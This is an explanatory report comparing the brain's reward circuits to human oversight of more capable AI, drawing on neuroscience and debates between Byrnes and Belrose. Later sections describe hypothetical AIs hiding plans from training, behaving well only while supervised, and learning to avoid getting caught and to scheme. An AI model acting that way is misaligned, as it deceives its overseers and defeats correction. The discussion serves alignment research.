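# Does the brain's reward system show that people can oversee AI stronger than themselves? The differences that limit the comparison

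## The reward system, the cortex and the problem of overseeing stronger AI

The brain's reward system is a set of circuits that make some experiences attractive and others unpleasant. A hungry animal does not have to learn to find food rewarding, or an injured one to feel pain. Much of the system sits in small structures deep in the brain. The cortex, the large folded sheet on the brain's outer surface, handles vision, language, planning and most of what people mean by thinking. The cortex is much more capable than the reward circuits, but they strongly influence the goals it develops.

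Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) find this arrangement encouraging. Developers steer AI systems partly by having people judge their outputs, and it is unclear whether that will still work when people cannot judge what the systems do. If small innate circuits can shape the goals of a far more capable cortex, then a weaker overseer can at least sometimes steer a stronger learner, and the brain is an example. This report calls that claim the *brain precedent*. Whether it holds depends partly on how the reward circuits work, which neuroscientists do not fully agree on.

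### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, proposes a division that suits the comparison well in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026). He sorts the parts of the brain by whether they do anything useful before they have learned. A part "learns from scratch" if its output early in life is random and helps the animal no more often than chance would, and if it becomes useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) also learns from scratch. So does any memory store, because it is no help until it holds some memories.

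By that test, what Byrnes calls the *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex. He counts the hippocampus as cortex and splits the amygdala between cortex and striatum. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the volume of a human brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes puts the whole learning subsystem at over 90%. The rest is the *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

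The striatum and the amygdala lie below the cortex, but they learn too. The claim that "subcortical circuits steer the cortex" is therefore imprecise, because much of the subcortex belongs with the cortex as part of the learner.

A cortex that learns from scratch still gets its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as the rate of learning in each area from the genome. In Byrnes's view, the genome does not supply the content. The steering subsystem also changes with experience, but in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens as the mouse wins fights, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which keeps a single tally and has no model of the world.

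The steering subsystem consists mostly of rules. Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), compares them to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that carries out specific requirements, such as which form a tax return needs in each state. For instance, an under-nourished animal needs a circuit that makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. Some rules act without the learner's help. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Other rules, the *innate drives*, make a state rewarding or unpleasant. On this account, these drives are the main reason squirrels and humans have such different interests even though their cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms. The squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human one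 rewards social standing, among other things, though Byrnes admits that he is simplifying.

He also holds that every human motive, from wanting lunch to loving justice, ultimately comes from innate drives. He argues that a chain of reasons has to end at something a person simply finds good or bad, and that a system that only learns to predict the world has no such endpoint. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but do not care about the answers.

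In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, the neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) apply the scheme to recent atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep structures have the greatest variety of neuron types. Chen and Macosko explain this by proposing that a general-purpose learner grows by repeating the same units, whereas each innate reflex or drive needs its own hardware. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and they credit Byrnes with the idea, so it is not an independent discovery of the same division. A count of cell types also cannot show that the cortex starts out empty, since identical cells could still have innate connections. The atlases do count against assuming that the steering subsystem in the brain precedent is simple because it is small.

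The claim about the empty cortex is the most disputed part. Byrnes expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Other researchers use the term "evolutionary pretraining" to mean that the cortex can already do useful things when life begins. To support his claim, Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who argued in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do, and Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Such evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have argued for decades about whether a newborn who sticks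 out her tongue at an adult is imitating anyone. Byrnes is confident of his hypothesis but says he cannot tell how mainstream it is, because few neuroscientists have asked the question in his terms. The answer directly affects the brain precedent, because if the genome also wrote some goals or concepts straight into the cortex, reward explains less of what people come to want.

Neuroscientists have rejected the "reptile brain" story that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In this "triune brain" model, a reptilian core evolved first, an emotional "limbic system" grew around it, and the neocortex arrived last. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and even a fruit fly has a learning centre, the mushroom body, alongside a separate region that also receives odour signals. Chen and Macosko therefore divide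 the brain by what each part computes, not by its age. The relative sizes of the parts did change, however. According to figures Byrnes collects, the telencephalon, a region that is mostly cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

### What the reward signal carries

A drive settles what counts as a reward. To learn from rewards, however, an animal needs to know when its expectations were wrong, since a reward that it fully expected has nothing to teach it. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, appear to supply this information in the form of a *reward prediction error*. The usual formula comes from temporal difference learning, an algorithm for learning from reward that AI researchers also use:

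δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The error is δ, and r is the reward that arrives at this step. V(now) is the learner's estimate of how much reward is still to come from its present situation, and V(next) is the same estimate for the next situation. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 unit, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. At first the juice comes without warning. The monkey expected nothing beforehand and expects nothing afterward, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire faster than usual.

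Now the experimenter shows a light just before each drop. Every pairing moves the estimate for the light by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the first pairing raises V(light) from 0 to 0.1. The second drop then produces an error of only 0.9, which raises V(light) to 0.19, and after many pairings V(light) is close to 1. The monkey now expects the juice when it arrives, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. It still cannot predict the light, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light appears. The response has moved from the juice to the light. If the experimenter then shows the light but withholds the juice, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice was due, and firing drops.

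Schultz and colleagues recorded this pattern in macaques in 1997, as the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts. Later recordings showed that the size of the response also varies with the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), the response has less range when the reward is smaller than expected, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

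The pattern is real but not uniform. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) found it across a group of 44 neurons, but only 13 of them changed their firing significantly for unexpected reward and only 7 for missing reward. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) reported that some dopamine neurons in rats do the opposite and fire more when an expected reward fails to come. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, point out that experiments also contradict some predictions of the underlying theory, temporal difference learning, and they offer a different model. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) challenges the theory more directly.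 It found that mice learned more from each reward when the wait between rewards was longer, so the total they learned over a fixed period was the same. Standard models imply that more pairings of cue and reward in that period would have taught them more. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still rank the prediction error hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

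The brain precedent can survive most of this. It requires innate circuits to contribute to a signal that changes what the rest of the brain learns, and the rival models keep a teaching role for dopamine. Where the terms in the formula come from probably matters more. On Byrnes's division, only r comes from the innate side. Both V terms are estimates that the learner has built up, and with experience they account for much of the error signal, which is why a light that delivers no juice can produce as large an error as the juice once did. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes this as the strength of the algorithm, since learning can continue without any reward present and can connect events that are far apart in time. An overseer of this kind therefore does not have to score every step, and much of the feedback comes from the learner itself.

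### How innate circuits respond to learned ideas

The steering subsystem can reward only what it can detect, and it cannot directly interpret what the cortex has learned. For example, mice are more likely to survive if they flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is usually a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes. But because it learns from scratch, the neurons that will represent them are not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot specify how to connect them to the circuit for running away.

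Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own senses. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that receives visual input separately from the visual cortex and responds to a fixed set of innately important patterns, including faces and snakes. Taste and smell are similarly duplicated. Byrnes thinks this duplication is good design, though some authors consider it clumsy, and he says he would build an artificial system the same way. The duplication matters for oversight because it gives the overseer a source of information that does not pass through the learner.

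But innate detectors can recognise only some of the things people care about. No brainstem circuit can recognise debt, soy sauce or a professional reputation, yet people have strong feelings about all of them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. Part of her shame comes from the steering subsystem, even though it has no concept of colleagues or science.

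Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls *Thought Assessors*. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum. Each learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight from a predator. It starts with connections from many neurons in the learning subsystem. When the real signal arrives or fails to arrive, the connections that helped the prediction stay and the others weaken. The steering subsystem receives the predictions and applies its fixed rules to them. For example, it can't use a person's thought about eating sweets directly, but it can use the resulting prediction of a sweet taste.

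Laughter shows how this could work over a childhood. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are slight signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo, and researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. An assessor for laughter learns which patterns in the cortex come just before a laugh. As the child learns about manners and status, some of these new ideas turn out to predict laughter too. Eventually a socially awkward moment can make the child laugh, even though the hypothalamus has learned nothing about manners.

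If the model is right, the overseer needs only to give correct answers in the cases it can detect, without understanding the learner's ideas. The learner then extends those answers to the other cases. They may not extend well, because a Thought Assessor gets a correction only when some innate circuit has independent evidence for one.

The evidence for Thought Assessors is indirect. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and practise it, and their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. Reward signals can therefore depend on something learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that feed different compartments of the mushroom body, which suggests that having many specialised teaching signals is evolutionarily old. Neither finding identifies a Thought Assessor in a mammal. According to an Asterisk essay that favours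 the theory, it is "far from validated in its details" and testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

### Training AI from human ratings

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, a long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining alone does not make it follow instructions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI, describes the main method developers used to teach models to do so, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Since nobody can rate every output, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's ratings and score the first model's outputs. But a reward model that learns from human judgments will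 also learn the mistakes in them.

The method works well when people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues consider a system more capable than any human that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Raters cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the system answers questions about it honestly. They can still rate the code, but their ratings will reflect how it looks to them, and training will strengthen whatever behaviour gets high ratings.

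This is the oversight problem, which Burns and colleagues state as "how can weak supervisors control models much smarter than them?" They are hopeful because a strong model may already have the knowledge needed to judge whether its code follows the instructions, so the weak supervisor would only have to draw that knowledge out, not teach it. They test this idea by training strong models on weak models' answers and measuring how much of the difference in ability the strong models make up, which they call the performance gap recovered.

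A human rater reviewing the million lines is in roughly the position of the brainstem, which cannot understand a mortgage. People with mortgages still eat, keep away from cliffs and care about their friends, so the brainstem still has some influence over what they do. Whether this should reassure AI developers depends on which parts of the two cases correspond, and the match is not exact. Byrnes compares the innate drives to a reward function, the code that defines success for an artificial learner. People write that code, which would put them in the place of evolution rather than the brainstem. Chen and Macosko doubt that current language models have a proper counterpart to the steering subsystem at all. They contrast the brain's many opposing drives with a reward model that developers apply to a network after most of its training is over.

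| | In the brain | In AI trained from human ratings | Status of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer** | Steering subsystem, under 10% of brain volume, with mostly innate rules | Human raters and the reward model that stands in for them | Disputed. People who design rewards may correspond to evolution instead. |
| **Learner** | Learning subsystem, over 90% of brain volume | A language model that has already been through pretraining | Disputed. On Byrnes's account the cortex has no knowledge when reward begins, whereas the language model has a great deal. Other researchers deny that the cortex starts empty. |
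| **Signal** | Rewards, dopamine prediction errors and many other innate signals, which continue for life | Ratings, or the reward model's scores | Disputed in part. Both reinforce some behaviour over other behaviour, but the brain's signals are more varied and start at birth. |
| **Standard of success** | Reproduction, or else the satisfaction of the innate drives | The system does what people intend, including where they cannot check | Disputed. The two standards for the brain can give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. |

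## The case that the brain shows a simple overseer can shape a stronger learner

The best-known argument for the brain precedent comes from the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Belrose (2023) made it in *AI pause will likely backfire*, as part of a case against halting AI research. She and Pope repeated it later that year in *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They claim that simple reward circuits reliably give people certain motives, and can do so because they change the learner directly.

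### Shared motives from simple rewards

Belrose starts with the motives that people share. Almost every animal with a brain has an innate reward system, and she argues that in humans it produces a set of "motivational invariants", such as empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge on those who harm them. She imagines an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. This observer might have predicted, correctly, that these motives would survive every later change in culture because the same circuits would keep producing them.

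The circuits do this even though the genome has room for only a short description of them. Belrose calls their output "easy-to-trick reward signals that are simple enough to encode in the genome". She infers that if such crude signals can give billions of people similar motives, similarly simple reward functions could align a general AI, at least one at the human level. Developers already use reward models far too large to fit in a genome, so "we may be one step ahead of our own reward system".

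Some people who accept this argument go further and reason that if one simple function of sensory data can produce human values, many others probably could too. Evolution also found a working set of circuits by trial and error, which suggests that a reward function need not be very precise. If they are right, developers would not have to copy the human drives exactly. But humans all have roughly the same drives, so comparing people with one another cannot show how many other sets of drives would give an acceptable result.

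There is some support for an innate core of human motives. The psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed the pyramid of needs in 1943, thought these needs rest on innate and universal predispositions. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) rebuild his pyramid in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, using later work in evolutionary biology and anthropology. It is harder to say what belongs in the core, and Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) note in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* that researchers have proposed many different general systems of human motives. Belrose's three examples are plausible entries on any such list, but without an agreed list it is difficult to measure how reliably the circuits work.

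She also says that the reward system gives these motives to every human. That is too strong, because some people feel little or no empathy, including some with ordinary upbringings. Belrose herself writes that many people are selfish and antisocial when they can get away with it. She attributes this to the weakness of the methods that parents and societies use, and empathy to the strength of the reward system. But both influences act on the same people, and her essay offers no way to separate them. An overseer of powerful AI would need to know how often the method fails, and it isn't obvious from the human record that failures are rare.

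### Changing the learner from the inside

Belrose attributes the reward system's success to its access to the learner. Parents can reward a child, punish her or set an example, but they cannot see or adjust the connections among her 86 billion neurons. Belrose calls this "black box" alignment and says it is unreliable because trying to change behaviour in one direction may push it in another. Children, for example, sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask just to be rebellious. The reward system acts directly on the brain's circuits, strengthening some behaviours and weakening others, which Belrose considers a crude form of "white box" alignment.

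On her account, AI developers have a much better version of the same access. They can read and change every weight in a neural network, while nobody has such complete access to a human brain. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's score on the measure the developers have chosen. *Gradient descent* then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the score, and the process repeats many times.

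This access would matter most if an AI were hiding its intentions. A child can behave well to earn a treat while planning to misbehave later. Belrose argues that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" in this way, because its calculation covers everything inside the network. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, the plan would take up circuitry without helping the AI earn good ratings, so training should tend to take that circuitry apart and reuse it for something that does help.

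This depends on the plan lowering the AI's score, because gradient descent responds only to effects on the score. If a plan has no effect on anything the AI does during training, the score creates no pressure to remove it, and a plan that makes the AI behave well to avoid suspicion could even improve the score. Belrose relies here on a tendency of gradient descent to favour the simplest solution that performs well. That tendency may exist, but the brain is weak evidence for it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. He suspects that this is because the brain changes desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent.

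Belrose replied to him in an online discussion, asking why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how anyone could know that it doesn't. This is a fair defence of her claim about shared motives, which doesn't require the reward system to remove every other motive. But it makes the brain an example of a system that reliably instils some motives, not one that removes hidden ones.

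### "We are the innate reward system"

Belrose then applies the argument to AI: "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Belrose adds that the values human feedback will produce are not hard to predict, because they will be "the obvious values", meaning the ones an anthropologist or psychologist would say the AI seems to show during training.

Byrnes, among other objections, wrote that he could not make sense of the sentence for an AI that learns as the brain does, and was not quite sure what it meant even for language models. Belrose answered that it "just means we are directly updating the AI's neural circuitry with white box optimizers". She also rejected his view that her case applies only to systems like today's language models. She thought it holds for almost any AI that developers align by directly changing its internals, but not if they can only offer it incentives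 from outside. She added that even with written instructions alone, developers would be better off than people trying to influence other people, because developers can run many controlled experiments.

Her reply makes the comparison clearer but narrower. On this reading, developers resemble the reward system in how they can change the learner, regardless of what they know about its behaviour. A direct method of changing an AI makes a reward more likely to have an effect, but it does not make the reward correct. So the case for the brain precedent depends mostly on Belrose's other claim, that crude, easily tricked rewards can still produce good motives.

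The anthropologist has a similar limitation. He can watch adult humans and predict that their descendants will be like them. He does not have to predict from an unfamiliar species' reward circuits what its adults will want. Developers can watch an AI during training, as Belrose suggests, but they also need to know whether the values it shows there will last once it gains new abilities.

Belrose's inference from the brain covers AI "at least" at the human level, and she does not claim that it settles the question for AI much more capable than people. For more capable AI, *AI is easy to control* adds a separate argument, that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation", perhaps indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted this provided that each generation really shares the goals of the one before. He objected that developers might instead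 only have safeguards that stop each new generation from causing a catastrophe while people use its work. AIs that behave well only under supervision could then abandon their overseers once they were doing tasks that humans found extremely hard to check. The brain has no such chain, because the same reward circuits oversee the same cortex throughout.

Elon Musk has suggested a related arrangement, in which AI would serve the human cortex much as the cortex already serves older drives.

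### How a small critic can train a large actor

Even if reward circuits do shape human motives, it is not obvious how. A reader of Byrnes's work asked him about this in terms of reinforcement learning, where an *actor* chooses what to do and a *critic* evaluates the results. The steering subsystem has roughly a tenth of the brain's volume, and its design has to fit in the genome. If it is the critic, the reader asked, how can it train an actor about ten times its size?

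The reader was thinking of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by trying to beat the other, and progress stalls if either wins almost every time, so designers try to keep them evenly matched. Evolution does not seem to have kept the brain's learner and critic evenly matched. Much of the growth of the human cortex took place in the last few million years, and the reader found it striking that the critic had not grown to match. He wondered whether limits on what the genome can specify explained this.

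Byrnes objected to treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals, and the reader agreed that "supervise" was probably the wrong word. His objection weakens the comparison with adversarial networks, where one network is trained to fool the other. The puzzle remains, because the critic still has to produce useful signals about an actor whose thoughts it cannot understand.

One proposed answer is that the critic only has to detect outcomes. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and received 1 point for checkmating its opponent, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. From this it learned to judge which positions are promising, and Byrnes estimates that those judgments contain millions of bits of information. The code that awards the points uses none of that information. Likewise, a person who knows only the rules can say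 who won a game between grandmasters. Byrnes thinks the human innate reward function might take dozens to hundreds of lines of simplified code, although an adult's preferences are at least as complicated as AlphaZero's.

Brain volume is therefore a poor measure of how well a critic can judge. A tongue detects sugar however the animal obtained it, so a circuit that rewards sweetness will strengthen the behavior that led to fruit, whether it was a clever plan or a lucky accident. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued more generally that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually easier than discovering one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

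The answer works only if the critic can recognise the outcome that matters. The aim of chess is checkmate, which a program can identify with certainty. Animals have no such test for success in life. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay that also treats nature as a model for AI, describes reward signals as the brain's best guesses about what might be useful, based on cues from the environment. A sweet taste usually means food, but the tongue detects the taste, not the nutrition. People who rate AI-written code have the same problem, because it is easier to see that a program runs than that it is safe.

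The other proposed answer is that the critic can use concepts the actor has learned, as the Thought Assessors in Byrnes's model do. This would let a small critic use some of the larger system's capacity. The reader compared it to a learned form of *interpretability*, the field that studies what the internal activity of a neural network represents.

Developers already do something similar. They often build a reward model by adding a small component to a language model that turns the model's internal activity into a score. The language model supplies the concepts, and human ratings teach the component which of them go with approval. Millidge takes the component's small size as evidence that values are easier to learn than the abilities needed to act on them. The component may also be small because it is learning which outputs raters tend to approve of, which is easier than learning values.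 If a rater cannot tell safe code from code that only looks safe, her ratings cannot teach the component to use the concept of safety instead of the concept of appearing safe, even if the language model has both.

Neither answer is specific to humans, and experiments on other animals show more clearly how an innate signal and a learned idea combine.

### Rats that had never needed salt

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they seek it out when they are short of sodium. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of research on desire and reward, people also find food more pleasant when they are hungry, and even the taste of seawater becomes rewarding when they are deprived of sodium.

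Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to test whether a new bodily need could change the appeal of something an animal had learned to avoid. They put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. After eight seconds the lever withdrew, and a tube squirted a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to keep away from the lever. A different lever came before sugar water, and the rats approached it eagerly.

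The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that caused a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, it came without any salt. The rats immediately went to it and sniffed and gnawed it as if it were attractive, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them.

Simple temporal difference learning does not predict this. Suppose the salty squirt was worth −1, so the learned value of the lever, V(lever), was also −1. When sodium runs low, the same squirt would be worth +1, but a learner that stores only a value for the lever keeps it at −1 until it tastes the salt again. The first new squirt produces an error of 1 − (−1) = 2. If each pairing moves the value by a tenth of the error, V(lever) rises to −0.8 after the first pairing and does not become positive until the seventh, whereas the rats needed no new pairings.

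The rats must have learned something more specific than "this lever is bad". The most natural explanation is that the lever made them expect a salty taste, and that their innate response to this expectation depended on their sodium levels. In Byrnes's terms, a Thought Assessor predicts salt, and the steering subsystem determines whether salt is currently good. The steering subsystem has no innate information about levers, but it can change how the rat responds to one because the rat has learned to associate the lever with a taste that innate circuits can evaluate.

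Other experiments also support this result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they chose to drink the sour or bitter solution without any salt in it, even if they had not tasted salt since the shortage began. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* presents such cases as a good fit for the theory that the body's current state changes how strongly a learned association motivates an animal from moment to moment.

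This is evidence that a simple signal in the brain can redirect complex learned behaviour without retraining it. However, the overseer here has unusually good information. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that sodium appetite depends on both a signal of sodium need and the taste of sodium, and that disrupting either one impairs it. Both come from the body's own sensors, so the overseer does not rely on the learner to report them honestly. Human raters have no comparably direct way to detect whether an AI's advice is honest.

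The experiment also provides little evidence about training by reward, which works by reinforcing behaviour. The rats had already learned what the lever meant, and the new need changed how they used that knowledge. Dopamine may not even be essential to that change. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that midbrain dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum closely involved in motivation, did not change salt appetite. Other dopamine pathways could still be involved.

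Experience can also alter the innate preference. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, gave rats salt solutions to drink for 24 hours. Rats usually prefer mildly salty water to plain water, but this single experience changed that preference. Neither going without water nor eating very salty food had the same effect. An overseer's innate standards may therefore still depend on its experience.

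### Chicks that learn whom to follow

A newly hatched chick stays close to its mother, but its genome cannot contain a picture of her. The chick learns to recognise her by *filial imprinting*, a rapid attachment to a conspicuous object seen early in life. Byrnes uses imprinting as a simple example of how innate circuits could attach a social reaction to something the animal has to learn about.

Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985), in *Interaction between Acquired Preferences and Developing Predispositions during Imprinting*, showed chicks either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. They then let the chicks choose between the two objects. Two hours after the exposure, chicks preferred whichever object they had seen. In tests at 24 hours, preferences had shifted towards the fowl, both in chicks that had seen the box and in chicks that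 had seen neither object. The chicks' preference for something about the fowl evidently did not come from seeing one.

That preference is very crude. Johnson and Horn (1988) found in *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* that it depended mainly on the head and neck. A stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, each attracted the chicks about as much as a junglefowl did, so the preference was not specific to their own species.

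What chicks learn is much more detailed. They can come to prefer one particular stuffed fowl over another that looks similar. Horn and his colleagues also showed that this learning can be separated from the innate preference. When they damaged a small region of the chick's forebrain, the birds no longer recognised the object they had been exposed to but still preferred a fowl to a box.

So an innate detector that cannot tell a hen from a polecat helps a chick learn to recognise individual hens. The detector directs the chick's attention to roughly the right kind of object, and the chick learns the detail itself. Optimists hope for something close to this when they say a weak supervisor could point a strong model towards knowledge the supervisor lacks.

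Much of the success comes from the chick's surroundings, though. In a normal nest, the first large moving thing with a head is almost always the mother. When it isn't, the same process can attach a young bird to something else. Goslings followed the ethologist Konrad Lorenz around, and the chicks in the 1985 experiment began to attach themselves to a red box. The chicks' innate preference pulled them partly back towards the fowl, but a chick has no circuit that can check whether the animal it is following is its mother.

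AI developers can arrange a system's training so that the obvious thing to learn is also the right one, at least in cases they understand. With the million lines of code, they may not know whether the two match. Chicks also imprint through exposure alone, without food or any other reward, and a chick gains nothing by misleading the circuits that guide it. Imprinting is good evidence that a rough innate bias can start detailed learning, but it does not test what happens when a capable learner can gain by exploiting that roughness.

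## The case that the brain shows how to design rewards, not that people can oversee AI

Byrnes accepts much of the neuroscience behind Belrose's argument, including that innate drives are fairly simple and make most people care about others. But he doesn't think this shows how to oversee an AI. He thinks developers might instead be able to copy some of the brain's reward designs, which already work in humans.

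### Two parts of one agent

"Supervision" suggests two agents with their own goals, one checking the other's actions. Byrnes objects that neither subsystem of the brain is such an agent. Wanting to get out of debt requires both the innate drives of one and the learned ideas of the other, and the goal belongs to the whole person.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes criticises the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins for attributing urges to the brainstem and desires to the neocortex, a division that is part of why Hawkins plays down the risk of human extinction from AI. If every motive traces back to innate drives, as Byrnes holds, a cortex without a brainstem would have neither urges nor desires. Byrnes also notes in *Inner alignment in the brain* that reward is only one of the signals the neocortex receives from lower parts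 of the brain, and that it sends information back to them, so the relationship is more complicated than a supervisor scoring a learner.

Belrose could reply that this supports her argument, because if a set of rules with no goals or understanding can shape a human being, people should manage at least as well. But the example is then about a reward function, which developers write in advance, rather than about people watching a capable system and judging what it does.

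Byrnes has considered putting people in the steering subsystem's place, but he can't see how to make it work. Even if people could keep pace with an AI's thoughts, those thoughts would be patterns of activity in a huge learned network, full of concepts the AI had invented. He compares the task to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is playing from a record of the connections in his brain. A reader pointed out that Carlsen's own steering subsystem doesn't understand chess either, and that people could train Thought Assessors to report on things people understand. Byrnes agreed and revised his text in March 2026. He wrote that people could perhaps grade a scorecard with entries for honesty and rule-following, but that software could do the grading instead, because everyone already knows that honesty deserves a good grade. That would leave people to decide what goes on the scorecard.

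They could also press a reward button whenever they liked what the AI did. Byrnes thinks the wire from the button would be a sense organ for the steering subsystem, like the tongue. For an AI built like a brain, this contradicts Belrose's claim that "we are the innate reward system", because the reward system would be code and people's approval would be one of the things it detects.

### Simple drives that nobody can write down

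Belrose and Pope's essay describes parents and societies shaping children into kind adults with crude methods. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes objects that this mixes up two explanations of why people are sociable. The first is upbringing, and the second is innate drives that make children want to fit in and copy people they admire. He favours the second so strongly that thanking parents for a child's kindness sounds to him almost as absurd as thanking them for her four-chambered heart. He accepts that parents can do great harm, for example by starving a child or cutting her off from all human contact.

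This may understate the role of upbringing even by his own later account, in which an innate drive makes people want approval but the people around them largely determine what earns it. Still, if innate drives matter more than upbringing, developers need to know what those drives are. Byrnes says that nobody can yet write down the ones behind compassion, and that a simple solution is no help until we know what it is.

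Byrnes argues that general intelligence does not depend on the usual human social drives. High-functioning sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions, is also generally intelligent. Developers could therefore build a very capable AI without such drives. They would not need the human drives if many other simple reward functions worked just as well, but it is risky to assume that concern for others comes with intelligence.

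Developers might hope to get the innate drives indirectly, by training a reward model on human ratings. Byrnes argues that this captures something other than the drives themselves. For example, he places the innate drive behind laughter in the hypothalamus, but decades of jokes, friendships and embarrassments have shaped that drive into an adult's sense of humour. A reward model trained on people's ratings of jokes learns roughly what adults find funny, and has little to do with the circuit that made them laugh as babies. So the circuit's simplicity is no reason to expect the reward model to be accurate.

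Byrnes calls this a narrow argument and says he might agree that reward models capture adult preferences well. Those preferences could be the better target for some purposes, since developers want an AI that respects what adults value now, and a drive copied from the brain might develop into something else in a machine. But the evidence for that would have to come from tests of reward models, because the brain has no circuit trained on adults' considered opinions.

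### From punishing lies to punishing getting caught

Byrnes's most important objection is about what a reward can detect. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reinforcement learning (RL) reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions or their effects on the world. Examples include the score in a video game and the reward models that developers use for chatbots, which score the text a chatbot produces. Other rewards depend partly on what happens inside the learner. Programmers sometimes reward an AI for curiosity, and Byrnes thinks many human social drives respond to a person's thoughts.

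Developers who punish an AI for lying can punish only the lies they notice. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to *scheme*, which means appearing cooperative while looking for a chance to do something its developers would never allow.

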